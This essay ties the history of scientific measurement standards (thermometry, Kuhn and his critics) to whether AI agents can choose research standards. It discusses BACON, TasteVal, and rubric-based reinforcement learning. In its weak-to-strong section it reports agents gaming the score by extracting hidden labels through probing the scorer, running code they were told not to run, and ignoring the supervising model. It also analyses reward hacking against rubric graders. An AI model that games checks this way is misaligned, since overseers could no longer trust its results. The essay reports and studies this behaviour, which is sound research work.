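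Cavendish's method worked much better, although nobody fully understood why. About a century later, John Aitken found that steam can cool below its supposed condensation point without condensing in dust-free air. Steam had seemed a reliable standard largely because air on Earth is nearly always dusty.

### Regnault's comparisons

Even with two good fixed points, thermometers gave different readings between those points. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26. Chang calls the difficulty of choosing among them the problem of nomic measurement. An experimenter wants to infer an unknown temperature X from the height Y of a liquid, and so needs a rule X = f(Y). To test the rule, the experimenter needs values of both X and Y, but can find X only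 by using the rule. A good theory of heat might supply the rule, but physicists would need thermometers to develop such a theory.

De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. When he calculated 40 degrees, on a scale where water boiled at 80, a thermometer filled with mercury read 38.6, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. He concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. Physicists at the time thought heat was a substance, which they called caloric, and their theories of it gave contradictory corrections. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder.

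In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace used a theory of caloric to argue for air thermometers, according to the NYU notes. He took the pressure of a gas to be P = K₁ρ²c² and its temperature to be T = K₂ρc², where ρ is the density of the gas, c is the free caloric in each molecule, and K₁ and K₂ are constants. Combining the equations eliminates c and gives P = (K₁/K₂)ρT. Density is inversely proportional to volume, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is proportional to its temperature, and an air thermometer is accurate. Nobody in 1821 could have known that physicists would later abandon caloric but keep Laplace's conclusion as a good approximation.

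Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, relied on theory as little as he could. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer shows the true temperature, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test, because when the air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of glass read 360.5 and mercury in another read 354. He then compared air thermometers containing air at different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C, but a thermometer containing another gas was almost three degrees off by 320°C.

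Regnault even used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in some thin tubes. Chang defends this by arguing that the tubes held little air, so any error would be small, and that the real test was whether the final readings agreed.

Agreement alone is weak evidence that thermometers are accurate, since thermometers that were all stuck at 20 degrees would agree perfectly. They would fail a further requirement, that a new standard should largely respect the old one, in this case the sense of touch, even if it sometimes corrects it. Regnault was also lucky that his test gave a clear result. Several types of thermometer might have passed it while disagreeing with each other, or none might have passed. His result also didn't apply to much higher temperatures. For pottery kilns, Josiah Wedgwood had devised a scale based on how much pieces of clay shrink.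 His critics preferred other methods that, according to NYU's summary of Chang, were just as poorly established and whose main strength was that they agreed with one another.

A better justification came later. William Thomson, the future Lord Kelvin, defined a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He based it first on Carnot's theory of heat engines, then revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* records that Joule and Thomson then showed that Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale for practical purposes.

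### Measure and theory in rounds

Chang calls this pattern epistemic iteration. Researchers start from knowledge they suspect is imperfect, use it to learn something new, and then use what they learned to improve the knowledge they started from.

NYU's notes give an example from Daniel Fahrenheit, who wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of fluids. The mixing vessel affected the result unless it was already at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, then mixing them and taking a reading. The experimenter repeats this, each time with the vessel at the temperature of the last reading, until the error is small enough.

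Mathematicians solve equations in a similar way. Newton's method starts from a guess x₀ at the solution of f(x) = 0 and improves it repeatedly, using xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − f(xₙ)/f′(xₙ). If the first guess is bad, the method may never converge. The same can happen in science, where researchers have no equation they can use to check whether their method will converge.

Some rounds add to existing methods, as when instrument makers put numbers on a thermoscope. Others correct them, as when the thermoscope showed that touch is an unreliable guide to temperature. Another round extended the scale into extreme cold. Cavendish measured the freezing point of mercury by assuming that mercury kept shrinking regularly until it froze. Claude Pouillet later compared an air thermometer, an electrical one and several alcohol ones. Their readings agreed at roughly −40°C, although none of the thermometers was beyond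 doubt.

Chang thinks researchers can measure progress by whether a new standard is more precise, more consistent, or applicable to more situations, but not by closeness to the truth, since they have no independent access to it.

### What agents would have to supply

In both cases many people tried different things. Agents can make far more attempts than eighteenth-century instrument makers could, but those attempts might not be independent. The people who tried to bottle electricity did so because they held a theory that their rivals rejected. Copies of one language model have all learned from the same text, so they might all overlook the same thing, as early writers overlooked the bouncing chaff. A laboratory could use several models, or assign each group of agents a different theory to develop. That would help, provided the agents kept working on theories that are described as mistaken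 in most of their training text.

Instruments may be the easiest part to automate, at least in research on AI systems, where most instruments are software. Regnault's approach also suits agents well. He could not measure how far a thermometer was from the true temperature, so he measured how well thermometers agreed, and a program can do the same. For example, an agent studying whether language models have beliefs could train many probes of each type on different sets of true and false sentences, and reject any type whose probes disagreed about new sentences.

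But an agent trying to increase agreement could end up with probes that all detect something irrelevant, such as sentence length. Thermometer makers had some protection against this because anyone could feel that boiling water was hotter than ice, but nobody has a comparable sense of what a language model believes.

*On Inventing Temperature and the realness of properties*, an essay by someone who works at METR, suggests a partial remedy. Agreement between measures is better evidence of a single underlying property when the measures work differently and agree over a wide range of situations. Agreement between a probe and the beliefs Smolin and Wilder infer from behavior would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between probes. The essay offers less hope for measuring how capable AI systems are, because one model may be better at programming and another at translating Latin, so there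 may be no single quantity to find.

Agents could also take part in arguments over standards. De Luc and Cavendish disagreed about steam, and later experiments largely supported Cavendish. Electricians stopped worrying about how many electrical fluids there were when they saw that no experiment could settle the question. A good language model seems capable of both kinds of reasoning. However, people also have to adopt a standard, and Nollet's school ended mainly because it ran out of members. A company could retrain all its agents to accept a new standard without waiting for a generation to pass, but then whoever chose the training data would decide which school won.

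The hardest problem is probably that success can take so long to become clear. Regnault chose air before theory supported the choice, and the role of dust in the steam point took about a century to discover. A developer who wants to train agents to choose good standards needs to tell them fairly soon which choices were good. Agents could shorten the wait where slow experiments cause it, but much of the delay with thermometers arose because physicists did not yet have a theory of energy. In the meantime, agents could judge a standard by its precision and consistency, as Chang says people do, but they would sometimes choose wrongly, as De Luc did when he favored mercury on the basis of careful measurements.

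### Kuhn's critics

The linguist and philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. She also pointed out that a field without a shared paradigm may have several rival ones rather than none. The schools of electricians, for example, each had their own favored experiments and their own idea of a good explanation. In a postscript to the second edition, Kuhn accepted that such schools have paradigms of a sort. Agents might therefore do competent work within each school long before the schools agreed.

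Imre Lakatos objected that Kuhn made the choice between paradigms a matter of mob psychology. He proposed judging a series of related theories, which he called a research program, by the revisions its supporters make when facts don't fit it. If the revisions also predict new facts, and some of the predictions come true, the program is progressing. If they only account for facts already known, it is degenerating. AI agents could count a program's successful predictions, but Lakatos admitted that a degenerating program can recover, so they could not use the count to decide when to give up on one.

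Larry Laudan thought Kuhn had tied theories, methods and aims too closely together. In his view, they often change one at a time, and scientists use the ones they still share to argue about the others. The history of the thermometer fits Laudan's account better than Kuhn's. Physicists with incompatible theories of heat could all accept Regnault's assumption that a thing has only one temperature at a time. If Laudan is right, agents could propose one new standard at a time, and people could examine each using the standards they already trusted.

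Many historians also dislike the idea that a single paradigm governs a whole field. Kindi's *Kuhn and the History of Science* quotes Andrew Pickering, who found that image "claustrophobic". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, it is controversial whether any revolution in Kuhn's strict sense has ever happened. For these reasons, Kuhn's account is more useful as a description of what some young fields lacked than as a sequence of stages every field must go through.

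### Dead ends and other routes

Electricity and temperature are both success stories, and they are famous partly for that reason. They cannot show how often fields with similar resources fail, so it would be a mistake to assume that those resources are enough. Alchemists had instruments, made many attempts and argued a great deal. Chang mentions alchemy as a "glorious dead end", which produced many useful discoveries although its aim of making gold led nowhere. Some current fields may be in the same position. Chang recalls that a group of psychiatrists invited him to a conference because their diagnostic categories changed with every new edition of the standard manual, and they worried that this meant the categories did not correspond to anything real.

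Kuhn thought a paradigm helps partly because it lets scientists stop arguing about fundamentals and study a few problems in great depth. That focus is important when there are only a few dozen electricians. With enough computing power, agents might instead succeed by pursuing several rival theories in depth at once and recording every bouncing piece of chaff in case it mattered later. They would also start with knowledge the electricians lacked, including modern statistics and the history of many other sciences.

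General knowledge of that kind may not help them much. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* opens by warning that rules of scientific method alone are not enough to determine a unique answer to many scientific questions. Even if agents managed without a shared paradigm, people who wanted to use their results would still have to decide which of the rival theories to rely on.

### Is AI alignment pre-paradigmatic?

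Researchers in AI alignment often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, which is why many of them have read Chang's book. Much of the dispute concerns mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a neural network from its internal activity. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* compares the field to the near-random collecting of facts that Kuhn described. The discussion includes a joke about someone who studies physics this way and finds entropy without recognizing it. Because the quantity goes up both when a system gets warmer and when two gases mix, this person decides that it must stand for two unrelated things.

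In June 2025 the researcher Lee Sharkey argued the opposite in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. He believes mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience and earlier research on artificial neural networks. Its researchers adopted the idea that networks represent things, and that a representation can be spread over many neurons. They also adopted methods, such as disabling part of a network to see what changes. Some of the standards are the same too. Interpretability researchers valued the discovery of an artificial neuron that responds to Donald Trump, much as neuroscientists had valued the discovery of a brain cell that responds to Jennifer Aniston.

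Sharkey sees two waves within this paradigm. In the first, which lasted until about 2021, it was an achievement to show that a network contained structure people could understand. But many neurons responded to several unrelated things, which was hard to explain if each neuron represented one feature. In the second, from 2022, researchers adopted the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons, and began using sparse dictionary learning to separate those features. But one feature often splits into several when researchers use a larger dictionary, results on practical tasks have been mixed, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of "feature". Sharkey thought the field had entered a crisis in Kuhn's sense.

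Sharkey also conceded that his view is subjective, and that someone who sees interpretability as a branch of machine learning could reasonably call it pre-paradigmatic. In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Adam Shai suspected that people who use the term mostly mean that the field has no useful paradigm yet, and asked what difference the answer would make to researchers. Sharkey was not sure it would make much. Another commenter doubted the link with neuroscience, since scientists in almost every field disable things to see what happens. Others complained that the field ignored older research on explaining machine learning, which had already run into many of the same problems.

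Masterman's distinction resolves some of this disagreement. Interpretability researchers have methods and exemplary results to imitate, but they do not agree on what the work is for. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes proposals to judge interpretability by how much it improves performance on measurable safety tasks, arguing that this would crowd out research aimed at understanding. Jang's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science* quotes a researcher at NeurIPS who said that the field was still asking what it means for an AI system to be interpretable. Eighteenth-century electricians similarly disagreed about what a theory of electricity had to explain.

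A field can improve its methods before it settles such questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which careless statistics made a dead salmon appear to show brain activity. The paper points out that psychologists responded to a wave of false results by announcing their hypotheses in advance, using larger samples and correcting for the number of tests they ran. Interpretability researchers could adopt these practices now, and agents could follow them and check whether others did.

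AI research as a whole is further from having settled standards. *Position* (2026) compares it with Kuhn's list of the qualities of a good scientific theory, which includes accuracy and consistency. It concludes that the comparison hardly makes sense, because most AI research does not produce theories meant to predict the results of varied experiments. In alignment, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny, one person did all the coding, and nobody has had time to replicate the claims of a new paper. Still, Regnault's work depended on comparing many instruments, and alignment researchers seem to do little comparable checking.

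Navaie also argues that alignment needs different standards from the rest of AI research, because alignment researchers must show that a system will not do something, even under pressure and in rare circumstances. Agreement between measurements helps less here, because tests can give consistent results in common situations and all miss the same rare failure.

One proposed way to make the question of paradigms more concrete is to train AI systems to do alignment research, using the field's existing record, and see how good they become. A poor result could mean that the field has no coherent standards to learn, or only that the models are too weak. Comparing them with models trained the same way for other sciences would help distinguish between these explanations.

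A good result would be harder to interpret. If people from the field graded the trained systems' work, a high grade would show only that the systems had learned the field's standards. Caloric theorists might have given high grades to a model trained on their writings, although caloric does not exist. A more informative test would train separate models on the work of rival research groups and compare their evaluations of the same new results. Models trained on the work of rival schools of electricians in 1740 would have given different answers about whether a theory needed to explain conduction, but models trained on work from 1780 would probably have given the same answer to that and many other questions.

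## Research that a program can score

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Programs that can find Coulomb's law in a table of measurements have existed since the 1970s. The best known is BACON, developed by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues. *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) describes the fourth version, BACON.4, which had a handful of general rules, none specific to physics or chemistry.

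If a quantity has the same value in every row of a table, BACON reports that as a law. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other, and if one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. It then adds the result to the table as a new column and treats it like the measured columns.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, D, to the time it takes to orbit, P. The table below shows BACON's rules applied to modern measurements listed in Wolfram's *Rediscovering Kepler's Third Law* (2019). Distances are in multiples of Earth's and periods are in days.

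| Planet | D | P | D/P (× 10³) | D²/P (× 10³) | D³/P² (× 10⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.3871 | 87.97 | 4.400 | 1.703 | 7.496 |
| Venus | 0.7233 | 224.70 | 3.219 | 2.328 | 7.496 |
| Earth | 1.0000 | 365.26 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 7.496 |
| Mars | 1.5237 | 686.98 | 2.218 | 3.379 | 7.495 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies D/P by D and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these two and gets D³/P², which is the same for all four planets to within a hundredth of a percent. This is Kepler's law that the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance.

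Simon and colleagues ran BACON.4 on six planets, using figures they said Kepler might have gathered, but the figures look cleaner than that. For five planets D³/P² comes to 7.500, but for Earth it is 7.496, which is also what modern measurements give for Mercury and Venus. Somebody probably calculated the figures for the other five planets from Kepler's third law, at least in part. BACON.4 could ignore only small amounts of noise, so clean figures would have helped it.

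The researchers also chose the variables. When they tested BACON.4 on the refraction of light, they gave it the sines of the angles instead of the angles. Snell's law says that the ratio of the sines is constant for a given pair of materials, so knowing to look at sines is already much of the discovery. *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984) describes a sixth version that coped better with noise but needed more guidance. Its user lists the variables, the values to try and the forms that a law may take, such as y = ax² + bx + c. The program then searches for the values of a, b and c that fit best, using correlation to measure success.

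Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983) say in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* that they were mainly studying how to get from given data to laws. They also say they debugged the early versions of BACON mainly on data for three laws, including Kepler's, so the program's success with that law is not much of a test.

Their main example is more impressive. Around 1760 the chemist Joseph Black worked out how to predict the final temperature of a mixture of two different liquids. Others had had the data for decades but could not explain why mercury, though much heavier, affected the temperature less than an equal volume of water did. Black gave each substance a number, its specific heat c, so that c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂ = (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)t, where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, t₁ and t₂ the starting temperatures and t the final one. Given data of the same kind, BACON also introduced a new number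 for each substance. It could therefore add a useful concept to the ones it started with, though only after instrument makers had settled how to measure temperature.

People can find Kepler's law in the same way without knowing that they are doing astronomy. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports an experiment in which 14 people received the distances and periods without labels, and four found the law. This suggests that much of Kepler's difficulty was in arriving at those two sets of numbers. The distances are from the Sun, for instance, so whoever drew up the table had already accepted Copernicus's arrangement of the planets.

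In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) complained that much of AI research skipped high-level perception, the process of making sense of a mass of complex data in terms of concepts. Researchers instead coded the representations by hand, and BACON was a leading example. Chalmers and colleagues thought that another program could not prepare the table for BACON, even in principle, because perceiving a situation and thinking about it are not separate processes.

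This objection is stronger against BACON as a model of how Kepler thought than against BACON as a tool. Simon and colleagues conceded that most science has less definite goals, and asked what Darwin was looking for beyond some way to order confusing data. Language models have since weakened the objection, because one model can read a description of a messy situation, pick out variables, make the table and search it. It is much less clear whether they pick good variables in a field that hasn't agreed on which ones are good.

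### Proofs without understanding

Mathematics requires proof, a stricter test than a column of equal numbers, and AI has now passed it on problems that specialists had failed to solve for many years. In 2026 an OpenAI system proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns lists of constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states, roughly, that no efficient method can always distinguish lists in which nearly all the constraints can hold at once from lists in which hardly any can. Many results about what computers cannot do, even approximately, depend on it.

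A mathematician can accept a proof that software has checked without trusting, or even knowing, who or what wrote it. By contrast, the gravitational-wave physicists whom Collins and Thorne describe refused to study a paper partly because they had never heard of its author. Automatic checking also lets a developer have a model make thousands of attempts and throw away those that fail, or train it on the successes.

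Understanding the proof takes longer. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, wrote in the autumn that his colleague Dana Moshkovitz had studied it closely with Khot, other specialists and the model GPT-6 Astra, and that she probably understood it as well as anyone. She then began giving talks to explain it. Checking a proof also doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. Here, Khot had supplied the conjecture, and two decades of research had shown why it mattered.

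Computer scientists could mostly ignore the difference between proving and understanding when hardly anyone could prove an important theorem without knowing the subject well. The organizers of STOC, the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing, believe this has changed. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems without the authors understanding the problems or the reasons for studying them. After long debates, the program committee adopted new rules for the 2027 conference as an experiment.

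Nobody may author more than five submissions. All authors must be human, give their names and make their papers public, whereas STOC's *General Information* for the 2026 conference specified double-blind reviewing. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose it.

Each submission also needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch it, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without considering its technical merits. Under STOC's call for papers, the committee will also give substantial weight to clear exposition and may reject badly explained papers without a full review.

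Reviewers can therefore reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its author cannot explain it. Whether a proof is correct remains clear-cut, but whether someone has explained it well is less so. Automation made an unusually firm standard insufficient in a mature field, although people usually expect a field's standards to become firmer as it matures.

Some of the reasons are practical. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, despite the limit of five per author. If most of them are correct, the committee has to choose among them on grounds other than correctness.

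The video may not be a reliable test for long. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides and organize the talk, so a diligent author could learn to present a proof without being able to extend it. That author would still have learned something, and the audience might too. FOCS, the field's other leading general conference, is consulting its community about what a conference is for. In *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio list four traditional goals and ask which should remain a priority. One is selecting and archiving the best work, and another includes spreading understanding.

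### TasteVal

Much of AI research has scores rather than proofs to check, and researchers can compete to raise those scores with as little computing as possible. Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal, published in October 2026, around this kind of competition.

The model under test, called the Researcher, only designs experiments and interprets the results. Claude Opus 4.8 always serves as the Coder, which runs the experiments. Human experts worked with the same Coder, which was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. A run ends after using one H100 (a GPU made for AI) for 40 hours, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

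Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that future models cannot learn the answers, but they describe one unused task. The Researcher has about five billion tokens (fragments of words) of raw web text in nine languages, and must choose 500 million of them to train a small model. The score measures how well the trained model predicts good text, with every language counting equally. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how many times to repeat the Zulu, and how much junk to accept to get more text. The Researcher can see its score on one set of texts, but the final result depends on another set that it never sees.

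The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand, and none could use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the time the model needs. If the baseline takes 40 GPU-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the lower of the two final scores, then average over runs and tasks.

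Among 20 tested models from 2023 to 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since.

Final scores have not accelerated in the same way. Measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, they have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. Diminishing returns are a likely reason for the difference. If each doubling of computing time adds the same amount to a score, a model that improves by that amount has doubled its multiplier, so steady gains in quality appear as exponential gains in speed. The 3.0-month figure measures how fast models are getting quicker at reaching results that experts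 can also reach, not how fast the results are improving. That speed matters a great deal to forecasts that treat taste as a multiplier on computing power.

The models also had weaknesses as experimenters. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same training, then disregarded any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

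Jaffe and Sherburn also asked a model to judge how original 540 of the models' final submissions were. Most used existing recipes or combined known techniques, some changed a technique substantially, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either; 72 percent combined known techniques and only 8 percent changed one. Competent combination may be enough to do well in forty hours on a well-defined task, in which case TasteVal provides little evidence about whether either group could invent something when it had to.

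The most important caveat is that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little noise, whereas researchers at the frontier usually have to devise their own imperfect measures of progress.

To see how much the score mattered, they made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score while they worked.

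Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed was in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. This is a small example of a model choosing a standard, and the newer model seems to have chosen better. But the task description still gave both models a good idea of what they were trying to improve.

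### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

TasteVal's Researcher never touches the code, but agents in an earlier experiment at Anthropic ran the whole process of proposing ideas, writing programs and analyzing results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave them a problem from alignment: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model stands in for the people and teaches a stronger model. The aim is to train the strong model using only the weak one's unreliable labels and still get the performance that correct labels would have given.

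The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If w is the teacher's accuracy, c is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and s is its accuracy after training with only the teacher's help, then PGR = (s − w)/(c − w). For example, with w at 60 percent, c at 80 and s at 75, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved judging which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the humans were adjusting known methods and spent far fewer hours. But the agents found working approaches in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

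The agents did best when each began from a different, rather vague suggestion, such as using the strong model's internal activity. Without these suggestions, they soon converged on a few similar ideas, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR. This supports the worry that copies of one model will not explore independently, but it also suggests that the remedy can be simple. A fixed sequence of steps made the agents less effective, because it kept them from testing a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment.

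The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. Others ran code they were supposed to judge without running. Some extracted hidden labels from the scoring system by changing one answer and seeing whether the PGR went up. Wen and colleagues disqualified such entries, but every patch they made led to new tricks. In TasteVal, by contrast, an auditing model found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute this partly to careful design of the tasks and prompts.

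Results were mixed when the researchers tried the methods elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Another scored 0.75 on math but worsened performance on coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, but they also observe that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with.

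A later study from Anthropic had more success with transfer. Agents looked for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. Their best method still worked on a model 4.5 times as large and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, but feedback seems to have mattered more than the number of ideas. When Wen and colleagues had Claude produce a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents did much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded well founded did not work. Agents that developed their ideas as they went could drop a bad one after a quick test.

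Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, which it says most alignment problems lack. Even here, the researchers could calculate the PGR only because they had the correct labels and hid them from the agents. People supervising a model that knew more than they did would not have such labels.

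## Training models when no program can check the answer

If a program can score a model's work, researchers can use the scores as rewards to train the model. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning. Several groups have tried to train research judgment in a similar way, using rewards that don't come from a program's score.

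### Attempt, check, update

The training repeats three steps. The model attempts a problem several times, writing out its reasoning and a final answer each time. A program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution, and scores it 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

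In a common version, the size of the adjustment depends on how an attempt's reward compares with the rewards of other attempts at the same problem. An attempt with reward r gets the weight (r − m)/s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all attempts at that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves some of the time.

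Training also needs a check that can run many thousands of times. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games, and factual questions whose answers are in a database as the areas that have one. Unlike a human grader, a program doesn't give a better mark because an answer is flattering or tedious to read. But a wrong answer can still pass, such as code that exploits a gap in the tests.

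Often no program can check the results of research. Citations arrive too slowly to use for training, and trying out an idea can take weeks of expert work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used 35 ideas that expert researchers had implemented, spending an average of 103.4 hours on each. At that rate, testing one group of eight attempts would take more than 800 hours of expert work, and training needs thousands of groups.

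### Rubrics graded by another model

One substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the fraction of criteria met becomes the reward.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) describes using rubrics to train a model to write research plans. The researchers had one language model read thousands of published papers and extract from each a research goal and a rubric listing what a good plan would need. A second model cut each rubric to ten items. The model in training saw only the goal, while a frozen copy of it graded its plans using the rubric and checked them for general faults such as vagueness and needless cost. Longer plans tend to satisfy more items, so the researchers penalized any plan over 750 words.

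They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. Nobody carried out any of the plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70 percent of the time, and the plans' average score rose with training from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36 percent of the time on feasibility and 44 percent on how clear the plans were to carry out.

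The gain held in other fields, at least judging by grades from three stronger language models. A model trained only on medical papers improved by 15 percent on machine-learning goals. On recent preprints from eight subjects, it did better than a model trained on preprints. This suggests that the models learned general habits of good planning, such as addressing every constraint in the goal.

A rubric taken from a paper is also biased toward plans that resemble the paper's approach. The experts considered 84 percent of the rubric items necessary for a good plan, but a plan that reached the goal by a better route could still lose marks for leaving out steps it did not need.

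Graders also make mistakes, and models learn to exploit them during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong grader. They periodically took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong one. Typical grading mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

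A better grader did not solve the other problem, the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three leading models compare a model's medical answers from before and after training with the strong grader. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. It is easy to list what an answer should mention, but impossible to list every way it might mislead. About 90 percent of the marks were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9 percent were for being correct or leaving something out.

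### How training spoils a measure

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the grader's score as J = r + B + ε, where r is the true quality of the answer, B is the sum of the grader's biases, such as a tendency to score long answers higher, and ε is random error. Training can raise J by raising either r or B. In reward hacking, B grows while r stays the same or falls.

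A measure of answer quality can be good before a model is trained on it and poor afterwards. For example, ordinary answers that cover more points may well be better, so coverage is a fair guide to their quality. But a model rewarded for coverage starts to include every conceivable point, producing answers unlike any that people used to write, and among those answers greater coverage no longer indicates higher quality.

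Since r can't be observed, researchers usually estimate it with a more expensive judge than the one used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used one that cost 20 times as much. The expensive judge's scores rose and then fell (by 22 points on a set of research questions), while the training judge's scores kept rising. If the training judge had only been too generous by a fixed amount, both scores would have risen together.

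Goel and colleagues saw the same divergence after about 120 training steps, when the plans began to fill with unnecessary detail, so they used the version from step 100. Stopping early works as long as somebody has a better judge than the one used in training. The developer of the most capable model has no stronger model to use as that judge and would have to pay human experts instead.

### Judges trained on preferences and citations

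The second substitute is a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Developers have long used reward models to make chatbots more helpful. For research, the preferences can come from experts. One reward model, covered in the next section, learned from the ratings of 6,749 scientists.

Experts' preferences are expensive to collect, and averaging them can hide disagreement. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to make 15 comparisons each between proposed research directions. Some had opposite preferences about the same pair. Fan and colleagues score each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, starting with weights that reflect the preferences of the research community as a whole. They then adjust the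 weights for each researcher and add rules for special cases. The resulting method predicts what a particular researcher will want to work on, which is useful in an assistant, but it does not determine which of two researchers with opposite tastes is right.

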